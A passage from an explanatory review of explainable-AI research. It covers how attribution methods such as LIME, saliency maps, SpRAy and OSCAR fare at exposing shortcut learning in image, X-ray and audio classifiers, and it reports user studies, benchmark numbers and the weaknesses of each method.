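It rose more when the workers saw messages chosen for coverage than when they saw random ones. With the chosen messages, they removed about 200 words along each path from the first round to the last, compared with 157 for random messages. They largely agreed on which words to remove. Of those 200 words, at least half of the workers selected 174, and all of them selected 68.

This is better evidence of practical value than the wolf experiment, because it measured the classifier's accuracy on new data rather than people's opinions of it. But it doesn't isolate how much LIME contributed to the improvement. A group that deleted irrelevant-looking words from a plain list of the most common ones might also have removed the headers. Words also suit this kind of repair unusually well, because a worker can strike out "Posting" and the classifier loses access to it, whereas there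 is no equally simple way to remove snow from a photograph classifier.

### Repeating the wolf experiment

Van Busschbach (2023) rebuilt the classifier for a bachelor's thesis at Utrecht University, *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*, and explained three of its predictions, without testing any human subjects. The original photographs were unavailable, so van Busschbach collected 30 new ones, using 20 for training and ten for testing. The logistic regression used pixel colours directly, without Inception, and classified seven of the ten test photographs correctly.

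LIME mostly highlighted patches of snow for a wolf and for a husky in the snow, much as in the original experiment. It also highlighted the wolf's brown leg. Van Busschbach checked the training pictures and found that most of the wolves had some brown fur in about that spot. Nobody had planned this pattern, so it is closer to the popular story than the original experiment is, but van Busschbach did not change the leg to confirm that the classifier relied on it.

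The third picture, a husky without snow, got a score of zero for every superpixel. Greying out parts of it never adds snow, so the classifier labelled every copy a husky and the linear model had no variation to fit. The scores were exactly zero because van Busschbach fitted the linear model to the classifier's labels. Fitting it to probabilities would probably have given small scores instead, but hiding patches would still be much better at showing that a prediction depends on the presence of snow than on its absence. The highlighted patches also moved somewhat with the random seed and the choice of a grey or black fill, though a reader could still see the bias each time.

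The best repeat with human subjects is by Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They trained an Inception network on a similarly biased set of huskies and wolves, and asked people to predict the network's labels rather than to say whether they trusted it. In each of three sessions, the 242 online participants studied five photographs with the network's labels, then guessed its labels for seven new ones.

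Some participants saw an attribution map with each of the five study pictures, and others saw none. A third group saw a map of what stood out visually in the photograph, which the team computed without the network. Colin and colleagues point out that the 2016 study lacked this control, which shows whether an extra picture alone makes people pay more attention. Nobody saw a map during the test. Half of the network's labels were wrong, so a participant who just named the animal would score 50%.

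The table gives the percentage of correct guesses. Occlusion scores a region by how far the output falls when a patch covers it.

| What participants saw while studying | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 55.7 | 66.2 | 62.9 |
| Map unrelated to the network | 53.3 | 61.0 | 61.4 |
| Gradient | 53.9 | 69.6 | 73.3 |
| Gradient times input | 65.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 67.4 | 72.8 | 73.2 |
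| SmoothGrad | 68.7 | 75.3 | 78.0 |
| Occlusion | 71.0 | 75.7 | 78.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6 | 85.7 | 84.1 |

Colin and colleagues summarise the benefit of a map after K study pictures as a ratio:

Utility-K = P(ψ_K(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ_0(x) = f(x))

Here f(x) is the network's label for a new photograph, and ψ_K(x) and ψ_0(x) are the guesses of people who studied the same pictures with and without maps. Over the three sessions, people who studied with Grad-CAM maps averaged 82.5% correct and those without maps averaged 61.6%, which gives Grad-CAM a ratio of 1.34. Of the six methods, only Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad produced a statistically significant improvement over studying without maps.

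These results fill the largest gap in the 2016 study. People who saw more examples without a map were right only 63% of the time by the end, so longer exposure does not explain the gain. Extra attention does not explain it either, because unrelated maps did not help. A three-point gap between groups of about 30 people is weak evidence for Colin and colleagues' conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none. Their study supports using attribution maps for this task, but the six methods it tested did not include LIME, which made the task famous. The most similar method tested was occlusion.

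### Where maps stop helping

Colin and colleagues ran the same procedure on two other tasks. The second task, with 240 participants, used a network that separates two families of leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart. Maps helped again, but less, with a best ratio of 1.13. The plain gradient, one of the worst methods for the wolf task, tied for best with SmoothGrad. The team suspects that its speckled maps suit fine details such as veins but obscure large areas such as a background. The third task, with 241 participants, was to work out why a network confused kit foxes with red foxes. No method was significantly better than seeing no map.

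Colin and colleagues' explanation is that a map shows which part of an image the network relies on, but not which feature of that part. For huskies and wolves, the location is enough because the snow and the animal are in different places. Both kinds of fox have ears, so a highlighted ear doesn't show whether its length or its shape decided the label. In support of this explanation, the team found that the more alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, the less the maps helped. Standard measures of faithfulness did not predict which methods helped people.

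Snow is therefore close to the best case for an attribution map. If the camera had made all the wolves' fur look greyer than the huskies', the map would have highlighted the animal, and most people would have found that reassuring.

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. Of the 47 that included a comparison without explanations, 55.3% reported at least one benefit, 70.2% at least one null result and 29.8% at least one harmful effect. These percentages overlap because one study can report several outcomes, and they don't measure how large or consistent the effects were. The review set no minimum quality standard for including studies, and only about half of the 68 reported any statistical analysis of performance.

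How much maps helped people depended heavily on the task, and they rarely helped people classify images themselves. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) tested this with 161 participants on everyday images and 159 on dogs, divided into groups, one of which saw no maps. According to Müller's summary, the maps did not help people judge whether a label fitted an everyday object, and they made people worse at judging dog breeds in pictures altered to fool the network. Other studies in the review found that maps led people to agree with wrong predictions.

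Müller found the most consistent benefits in detecting biases and bugs, but the eight publications cited for this are less independent than they look. One is the 2016 LIME paper, two report interviews with AI developers, and two come from overlapping teams that include Colin and Fel. Two others, by Adebayo and co-authors, make the comparison missing from the wolf experiment. Participants who saw maps were less willing to recommend a biased model for sale and more willing to recommend a normal one, though they did not reject the biased model outright.

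The review also reports that maps are better for showing people that a model relies on an artefact than for ruling that out. In a 2018 study by Kim and colleagues, participants could not always tell from the maps whether a network was using the picture or a caption printed on it. Some of the developers interviewed stopped looking for further bugs once a few maps had shown them an apparent problem.

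## Whether attributions reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects

In the husky experiment, the researchers had introduced the snow shortcut themselves, and the snow was easy to see. An auditor who doesn't know what the shortcut is may never look at an image that contains it. The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues is the strongest test of whether attributions help such an auditor. Its motivating example is an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital tag in the corner.

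### Planting a tag, a stripe and a blur

The team used three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and naming one of ten dog breeds. For each task, they altered the training images of one class by adding a text tag reading "MGH", adding a pair of vertical stripes, or blurring the background. For example, when only the pre-puberty hand X-rays had the tag, a network could recognise that class from the tag alone.

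To check that a network really did so, they computed a spurious score. This takes images without the signal that the model does not already assign to the altered class j, adds the signal c, and finds the share that the model now assigns to j:

SC(f) = P(f(x + c) = j | f(x) ≠ j)

Here x + c is the image x with the signal added. Suppose a model assigns 200 untagged hand X-rays to stages other than pre-puberty. If adding the tag makes it label 180 of them pre-puberty, its score is 0.90. The team called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. Many models with real shortcuts probably score between these limits, so the shortcuts in this study should have been easier to find than most.

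The spurious score tests reliance directly, but only someone who already knows about the tag can compute it. The question was whether attribution maps would reveal as much to someone who did not know. The team made maps with four gradient methods and compared them in pairs:

- The known-signal measure compares the spurious model's map for a tagged image with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A high value is good, because it means that an auditor who tries a tagged image will see the tag light up.
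- The cause-for-concern measure compares the spurious model's map for an untagged image with a normal model's map for the same image. A high value is bad, because an auditor who has only untagged images will see nothing unusual.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' maps for a tagged image. A high value is bad, because the normal model's map will look as incriminating as the spurious model's.
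- A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the normal model's map for a tagged image with the ideal tag-only map. Again, a high value is bad.

All four use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two pictures and equals 1 if they are identical. As a rule of thumb, the team counts 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Two pictures of random noise scored below 0.00023 in their trials. The table gives the averages for the tag in hand X-rays.

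| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the tag-only map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

In the top row, where the model relied on the tag and the image contained it, the maps marked the tag fairly well. The known-signal scores were moderate to high for dogs (0.71 to 0.88) and lower for knees (0.47 to 0.76).

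The bottom row weakens this finding considerably. A test had shown that the tag hardly ever changed the normal models' answers, yet their maps highlighted it too. For dogs, the normal model's gradient maps resembled the tag-only map slightly more (0.76) than the spurious model's did (0.71). An auditor who saw the tag highlighted in one of those maps would have learned almost nothing about whether the model relied on it. Guided Backprop had the best known-signal score on every task and the worst score on everything else, as one might expect, since its maps barely change when the model's weights do.

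The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that the maps don't help detect a spurious signal when it is unknown. But three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42 across the tasks, which is weak similarity on the team's own scale, so the spurious and normal models' maps did differ. An auditor may not be able to use that difference, because an auditor normally has only one model and no normal version to compare it with. Two normal networks trained from different random starts might also have maps that differ just as much, but the tables don't include that comparison.

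The blurred background was the worst case. Known-signal scores were between 0.13 and 0.35 across all methods and tasks, so the maps mostly missed the blur even when the image was blurred and the model relied on the blur. These numbers are in some doubt because another appendix table gives 0.49 to 0.92 for blur in hand X-rays, under a label that appears to describe the same comparison.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

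The team also asked 200 people to act as the auditor. About a quarter were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and another quarter had no familiarity with the field. The participants looked at dog breed models and rated how likely they were to recommend each one for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The team told only some of the participants about possible spurious signals.

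Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the model's predictions. The feature attributions were SmoothGrad maps. Influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction. The third method, TCAV, tests a concept the user supplies. To test for a tag, someone collects images with tags and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart from other images using the network's internal activations. TCAV then checks whether moving the activations in the "tag" direction raises the score of a given class.

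The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Spurious model, uninformed | Spurious model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the informed participants who used TCAV rejected the spurious model, with a median response of 2. No method led the uninformed participants to reject it, and the team concluded that none of the methods worked when the spurious signal was unknown.

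Among uninformed participants, however, every kind of explanation lowered the spurious model's median rating from 4 to 3, and the paper marks all three results as statistically significant. Influence functions may have made people more distrustful in general, since the normal model also got a 3, but with SmoothGrad and TCAV the normal model kept its 4. Those two methods therefore seem to have made people doubt the spurious model specifically, though only as far as the midpoint of the scale. A firm would have caught the flaw if it investigated every middling rating, but not if it deployed models unless somebody objected.

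TCAV worked for informed participants, but it can test for the tag only after somebody has thought of it. When the team compared only the scores for clinical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between spurious and normal models. They also tried ACE, which proposes concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and failed on the stripes and the blur.

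Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can expose a visible shortcut "provided the signal is known ahead of time by the practitioner". For attribution maps, they advise choosing an image that contains the suspected signal and computing the map for the class associated with it. Their conclusion is compatible with the better results Colin and colleagues got with huskies and wolves. Nobody told their participants about the background, but it was large and visible in the pictures they studied.

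### Differences that a computer can see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied within the year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) and first criticized the similarity measures. They drew artificial "ideal" heatmaps for a task with hearts and ovals. The spurious model's map marked only a planted stripe, and the normal model's map marked only the shape. Two such maps for the same striped image have nothing in common, yet the false-alarm measure gave them a similarity of 0.99. When the team replaced the maps with pure noise, the known-signal measure still gave 0.97.

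These results look incompatible with the near-zero SSIM that Adebayo and colleagues found for noise. The formula suggests a reason:

SSIM(x, y) = (2μ_x μ_y + C₁)(2σ_xy + C₂) / ((μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂))

The μ terms are average brightnesses, the σ² terms are variances, σ_xy is the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that prevent division by zero. If the values in the maps are small compared with the constants, any two maps score close to 1. Large areas where both maps are blank have the same effect. A score of 0.6 can therefore reflect different degrees of similarity depending on the images and scaling, so the rule of thumb for weak, moderate and high similarity may not apply from one study to another.

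Cardozo and colleagues proposed a measure that is easier to interpret, the Explainer Divergence Score. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models and generated explanations for all of them. They then trained a second classifier, using the explanations from 70 models of each kind, to tell from a single explanation which kind of model it came from. The score is this classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 30 models of each kind, where 50% is no better than guessing.

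The idea comes from information theory. If the two kinds of explanation are equally common, the classifier's average loss in bits is

ℓ = 1 − D_JS + E[D_KL]

D_JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if spurious and normal models produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. The last term is the extra loss from an imperfect classifier. The team had hoped to estimate D_JS from the loss, but the classifiers were seldom good enough for the last term to vanish, so they reported accuracy instead.

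The heatmaps were made with Integrated Gradients, and the images were simple shapes from the dSprites and 3dshapes datasets. The table gives the classifier's accuracy. "Clean images of other classes" are images that lack the planted signal and belong to classes that never had it in training.

| Planted signal | dSprites, all images | dSprites, clean images of other classes | 3dshapes, all images |
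|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 80% | 59% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83% | 69% | 99.6% |
| Noise over the whole image | 72% | 61% | 98.7% |

So the heatmaps contained information about the flaw, often where a person would see no sign of it. In 3dshapes, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time, even on clean images of other classes, whose maps have no visible sign of a shortcut. The other kinds of explanation also beat chance, with accuracy of 68% to 89% for influential training examples and 57% to 74% for concepts.

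This result counters the claim that the maps contain no usable trace of an unknown shortcut, but it doesn't give an auditor a way to find one. The team trained the classifier on 140 models it had already sorted into spurious and normal, all with the same planted signal. An auditor who could build such a collection would already know what to look for. The team also trained a separate classifier for each signal, so the main results don't show whether a classifier trained on stripes would detect a square.

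It is also unclear what the classifier picked up. On clean images of other classes, the "ideal" heatmaps gave 49% accuracy, because they were designed to be the same for both models there. The real heatmaps gave higher accuracy. Training on altered images may change a network's gradients in some general way, which would separate the two groups without showing which feature the spurious model relies on. Cardozo and colleagues similarly suggest that a shortcut in one class may change how the network processes unrelated classes.

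### Highlights on a watermark the model never learned

The false alarms in the tag experiment prompted the question of what makes a map highlight part of an image. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this with a translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs. They trained one group of convolutional networks on data where 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, a second group on data where half of each had it, and a third on photographs without it. Only the first group could learn the watermark as a shortcut.

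Those networks did learn the shortcut. They scored 0.92 (guessing would score 0.5) on new photographs with the same 80/20 split, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on the even split scored 0.89 on both sets of photographs.

The team then made attribution maps for the same test photographs with and without the watermark, using Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, Deconvolution and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs. They measured how strongly each map marked the watermark's position:

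RIW = average attribution in the watermarked area / average attribution in the whole image

This ratio was about 1 for photographs without the watermark. For photographs with it, the ratio was about 2, however the team had trained the network. The watermark's presence in the test photograph accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. The choice between the 80/20 and even training splits accounted for 2% to 3%. The ratio was highest for the networks that had never seen a watermark in training.

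A map that highlights a watermark is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it as a shortcut. Clark and colleagues think the maps mostly respond to whatever is bright or has sharp edges. To support this, they reversed the colour encoding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, and retrained the networks. Accuracy stayed about the same, but Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermarked area less attribution than the same area without a watermark. Integrated Gradients did the same for the networks that had seen watermarks in training. This fits the method's dependence on its baseline, because a baseline of zero changes from black to white when the encoding is reversed, and a bright watermark is then close to the baseline.

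This would also help explain the blur results. Blurring removes edges, so an attribution map that favours edges will tend to miss a blurred background and highlight a sharp text tag, whether or not the model relies on either.

The study may overstate the problem somewhat. The team used absolute values, which discard the sign of each attribution, so a watermark that counted towards "dog" looked the same as one that counted towards "cat". They also tested only one type of network, with default settings. Some of the highlighting may also have been faithful, in the sense that the watermark did affect the output. Networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean photographs and 0.87 when half of the photographs had one, so watermarks disturbed their output a little even though the networks had not learned any link between watermarks and dogs.

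### Suppressor variables

A feature can also improve a model's predictions even though it carries no information about the label on its own. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to cancel noise in another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model adjusts the reading for age. Age then gets weight in the model even though it doesn't predict the disease on its own.

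Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduce this to two features:

x₁ = z + η, x₂ = η

The label z is 1 or −1, and η is noise unrelated to it. Because x₁ − x₂ = z, the best linear model has weights 1 and −1 and recovers the label exactly.

Let z be 1 for a diseased lung and −1 for a healthy one, and let η be the exposure of the X-ray, which is −2, 0 or 2 with equal probability. The brightness of the lung is x₁ = z + η, and the brightness of an empty corner is x₂ = η. A model that uses only the lung and predicts "diseased" when x₁ is positive is right in four of the six possible cases. A model that uses only the corner can do no better than chance. A model that subtracts x₂ from x₁ is always right, because the difference is z.

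An overexposed X-ray of a diseased lung might have x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2. Compared with an average image, where both are 0, the Shapley values are 3 for the lung and −2 for the corner. The corner has no correlation with the disease, and removing it would make the model worse, but an auditor who saw so much weight on an empty corner would probably suspect a shortcut.

In a more general version, the two features have correlated noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The ratio of the best model's weights is then

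w₂ / w₁ = −c s₁ / s₂

The team illustrates this with variances of 0.8 and 0.5. If the correlation is 0.8, the suppressor then gets slightly more weight than the feature that carries all the information. Haufe and colleagues list gradients, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and LRP among the methods that give suppressors non-zero scores. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found experimentally that many popular methods have the same weakness.

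One remedy for linear models is a method called Pattern, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, Cov(x_j, f(x)). In the X-ray example, the output equals z, so the lung scores 1 and the corner scores 0. The calculation needs data as well as the model, because the weights 1 and −1 alone don't determine whether the second feature cancels noise or adds information.

Haufe and colleagues see the usual scores as a failure because they think a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. But the scores are right by the definition of reliance used so far, since changing the corner's brightness alone changes the model's output. The mistake is to infer from this that the corner predicts disease. Editing the image file can also have a different effect from changing how the X-ray is taken. Brightening only the corner of the file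 changes the output, but taking the same X-ray at a higher exposure brightens the lung and the corner together, which leaves the output the same.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) notes that the literature's definitions of a suppressor partly contradict each other, and treats the effect as a form of collider bias, in which two unrelated causes become informative about each other once their common effect is known. In the example, if the lung's brightness is 1, a corner brightness of 0 means disease and 2 means health. It is hard to call the corner's score simply wrong, because the corner determines the diagnosis when combined with the lung's brightness, even though it is uninformative alone.

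An auditor still needs to know whether a feature is a shortcut or a suppressor, because deleting a shortcut may make the model more reliable, while deleting a suppressor restores the noise it was removing. A suppressor can also cause problems if the model is used at a clinic that crops the corners of its X-rays. Haufe and colleagues apply the same reasoning to protected attributes, arguing that a high score for gender may mean that the model is removing gender-related variation from other features. That would change our understanding of what the model is doing, but probably not whether it is legal in US lending.

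### Newer vision models

Adebayo and colleagues tested a small convolutional network and a larger one, ResNet-50. Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use attention heads to control how much information each patch passes on. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) looked for heads that attend to the text printed on chest X-rays. One of the 144 heads gave the top left corner more than twice as much attention as the centre in 123 of 200 images (62%). When the researchers painted over the text with a texture matching its surroundings, the head's attention to the corner fell in 79% of the images.

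They then switched the head off in a transformer trained to diagnose chest X-rays. The diagnosis changed in 4.9% of the images where the head had attended to the corner and in 5.2% of the others. Switching off two more suspect heads raised these rates to 9.8% and 11.7%. If the model had relied on these heads for a shortcut, the diagnosis should have changed more often in the first group of images than in the second.

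Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that the information must also travel through other heads, and that their method found a shortcut that tests of the output miss. That is possible, but the results fit equally well with diagnoses that don't depend on the text. The head already attended to the corner when the network had been trained only on everyday photographs and couldn't have learned any link between printed text and disease. Retraining the whole network on X-rays raised the share of affected images only from 61.5% to 62.5%, a difference of two images. This may be another false alarm, in which a component responds to a high-contrast mark that has little effect on the answer. Comparing the diagnoses before and after painting over the text would test reliance more directly than switching off heads.

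Other researchers have tried to remove the need to pick the right image. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes a chest X-ray model designed to produce a picture of the features it uses to detect each disease, without a post hoc explanation method. After its developers added the tag "CXR-ROOM1" to images of enlarged hearts, the text was legible in the picture for that condition. An auditor could have noticed it without choosing a tagged X-ray, although the developers already knew it was there.

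*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates the search for shortcuts. Its method searches a vision transformer for concepts that strongly affect the model's prediction of a class but seldom appear with that class in unbiased data. It flagged graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. Earlier researchers had already found both shortcuts, which makes them a useful check on the method, but an unsuspected shortcut would be better evidence.

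## Searching a whole dataset and confirming a shortcut by changing images

An auditor is more likely to find an unsuspected shortcut if a program sorts the attribution maps for a whole dataset and shows which patterns recur. The auditor can then edit the suspected feature in the images and count how many predictions change.

### Clustering the heatmaps of one class

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. The team studied a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, and examined the class "horse" in five steps.

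1. Compute a heatmap for each horse photograph with LRP.
2. Shrink all the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar the heatmaps are to one another and group them by spectral clustering.
4. Use the eigenvalues from the clustering to judge how many well-separated groups there are.
5. Look at the photographs in each group and decide whether the highlighted feature is a sensible way to recognise a horse.

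Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, set out the mathematics of steps 3 and 4. One common measure of the similarity between heatmaps h_i and h_j is

s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical maps and falls towards 0 as they diverge. Let S be the table of all these similarities, D the diagonal matrix of its row sums and I the identity matrix. The clustering uses the eigenvalues of L = I − D⁻¹S. If the heatmaps form k groups with no similarity between groups, exactly k eigenvalues are zero. Real groups overlap a little, so the first k eigenvalues are merely small, and a jump after the k-th suggests that there are k groups.

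The horse heatmaps formed four groups. One marked the horse and its rider, and another marked hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two marked a photographer's source tag, one in vertical photographs and the other in horizontal ones. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. The tag formed two groups because the clustering compares heatmaps position by position. For the same reason, a shortcut that appears in a different place in every photograph may not form a group.

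The team had already seen the tag in individual horse heatmaps, although the case is often cited as SpRAy's discovery. SpRAy found the tag again without using that knowledge. It also found something new in a neural network trained on the same collection, a group of aeroplane heatmaps that highlighted the image borders. Developers had padded the photographs to make them square, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The team had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, so the aeroplane case is better evidence that a search can find a shortcut nobody suspected.

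That work is now seven years old, and the horse classifier used a technique that neural networks have since replaced. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended SpRAy to larger datasets by plotting the groups in two dimensions and using the eigenvalues to rank classes for inspection. But clustering still doesn't detect shortcuts reliably. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy works poorly when the features are complex or when very few images break the spurious link.

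### Comparing what three models highlight

A newer approach starts from a suspected attribute and looks for the image regions that link it to the task. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, call their version OSCAR. It compares three models:

- the task model under audit, such as one that predicts whether a person in a photograph is blond
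- an attribute model, which predicts the person's gender from the same kind of photograph
- a reference model, which predicts hair colour but learned from data in which gender and hair colour were roughly balanced

OSCAR divides every attribution map into the same regions and ranks the regions within each image. It takes each region's median rank over the test images, which gives one ranking per model. If the task model relies on gender, its ranking should resemble the attribute model's more than the reference model can explain. To measure this, OSCAR predicts both rankings from the reference ranking by linear regression and correlates what is left over:

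ρ = corr(e_task, e_attribute)

Here e_task and e_attribute are the differences between the actual and predicted ranks. A value near 1 means the task model departs from the reference in the same regions as the attribute model.

The team trained the hair-colour model on 10,000 faces, including only 25 blond men and 25 non-blond women. They built similarly skewed models to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, with sex as the attribute. The correlations were between 0.76 and 0.97. When the team added more images that broke the link, the correlation fell to around zero for X-rays and below zero for faces, while accuracy rose for the group with the lowest accuracy. So the measure responds to the strength of the shortcut, at least when the team controls that strength.

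OSCAR can find cues that people can't see, such as the traces of sex in a brain scan. But an auditor must already suspect that the model uses sex, have labels for it and have enough balanced data to train the reference model. The images must also be aligned, so that a given region shows the same part of the body in every image. OSCAR would be poorly suited to detecting snow behind a wolf, because neither the snow nor the wolf has a fixed place in the picture.

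OSCAR's single ranking can also hide a shortcut that affects only some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the same comparison separately for each image. This gives two maps per image, one of the regions the task model shares with the attribute model and one of the regions it shares with the reference model. The method then sorts the pairs of maps into eight recurring patterns, and an image can belong partly to several.

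In one group of face photographs, the model had misclassified nine of the ten most typical members. Nine of the ten were men and eight were blond, so most were blond men, whom the skewed training data lacked. This group was among those the team chose to display because they had the most errors. The team also used the groups to rank new images by risk of error. In most of the tests, which covered faces, birds, X-rays, tissue samples and skin lesions, the riskiest 20% of images contained well over 20% of the errors. An auditor with time to look at only some of the images could start with those.

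### Sounds, and shortcuts learned before the task

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) automated the step of naming what an attribution highlights in sound recordings. Their pipeline cuts a recording into tenth-of-a-second pieces, silences random pieces and estimates which ones most affect the classifier's output, much as LIME does with superpixels. It keeps the most important tenth of the recording, which six audio-language models then describe. A text model condenses the descriptions of 30 recordings into five concepts per class, and the pipeline reports a concept if at least three of the six audio models support it.

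The researchers trained five classifiers on recordings in which one class always came with a second sound. The table compares each classifier's recall, averaged over the target class and everything else, when the target recordings include that sound and when they don't.

| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with the sound | Recall without it | Concepts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter, applause |
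| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking, water splashing |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

Recall fell significantly in the first four rows, which the researchers took as proof that those classifiers had learned their shortcuts. The pipeline clearly named three of the four shortcuts. It described the fourth, wind, only as "continuous sound", though someone who played the recordings would probably recognise it. It did not report a clock for the dog classifier, which had not learned that shortcut, and it never reported the accompanying sound for five classifiers trained without it.

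There were no false alarms by that standard, but it is lenient. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the pipeline also reported "beep" and "explosion". The researchers suspect that the audio models mislabeled abruptly cut music and dense clapping. An auditor who didn't know which shortcut to expect would have had to investigate both.

The recall test isn't perfect either, because it compares different recordings with and without the extra sound. The bird classifier trained without wind also did better on windy recordings (0.845) than on the others (0.762), so the windy ones may be easier. That could account for nearly half of the drop in the bird row, but it can't account for the drop in the liquid row, where the classifier trained without speech scored 0.829 on both kinds of recording.

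A model can also learn a shortcut before anyone has chosen a task for it. Many developers start from a model that has learned general-purpose features from unlabelled images, or from images paired with text, and train only a small classifier on top. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) looked for shortcuts in those features. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

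The team built a COVID-19 detector on PubMedCLIP, a vision-language model for medical images. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. But the X-rays came from two collections, and in the one that contained the COVID-19 cases, the detector wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without COVID-19. The team then used a version of LRP that scores pairs of features, one from each image, to explain why a model treats two images as similar. It showed that the model treated the COVID-19 X-rays as similar partly because they had similar text printed on them. This analysis did not require the detector or any record of where the X-rays came from.

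CLIP, the general-purpose vision-language model, had the same weakness. The explanations showed that it matched pictures of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. When the team inserted a logo into every test picture, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Two other models, trained on images alone, ignored the logo but focused on people in photographs of fish. A flaw like this can spread to every classifier built on the same features.

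Researchers can also search the data without a model. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, rank every field in records of encrypted internet traffic by how much information it gives about the label, then have experts judge which of the top fields make no sense. This finds spurious correlations before training, but doesn't show which of them a model will use as shortcuts. Ranking fields one at a time can also miss a field that is informative only when combined with another, like the empty corner of the X-ray in the suppressor example.

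### Moving huskies onto snow

Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the source-tag shortcut by editing photographs. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the classifier's "horse" output but barely changed the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". An audit needs a count, like the spurious score that Adebayo and colleagues computed for hospital tags, rather than a few striking examples like these.

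For a wolf classifier, the auditor could take 100 photographs of huskies on grass that the classifier labels correctly, cut out the animals and paste them onto snow. The auditor would then paste 100 correctly labelled wolves from snow onto grass and count how many labels change in each direction.

| Huskies moved onto snow | Wolves moved onto grass | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Most become "wolf" | Most become "husky" | The label follows the background. |
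| Most become "wolf" | Few change | Snow is enough for the label "wolf", but so is the animal. |
| Few change | Most become "husky" | The label "wolf" needs both the animal and the snow. |
| Few change | Few change | Snow rarely decides the label in these photographs. |

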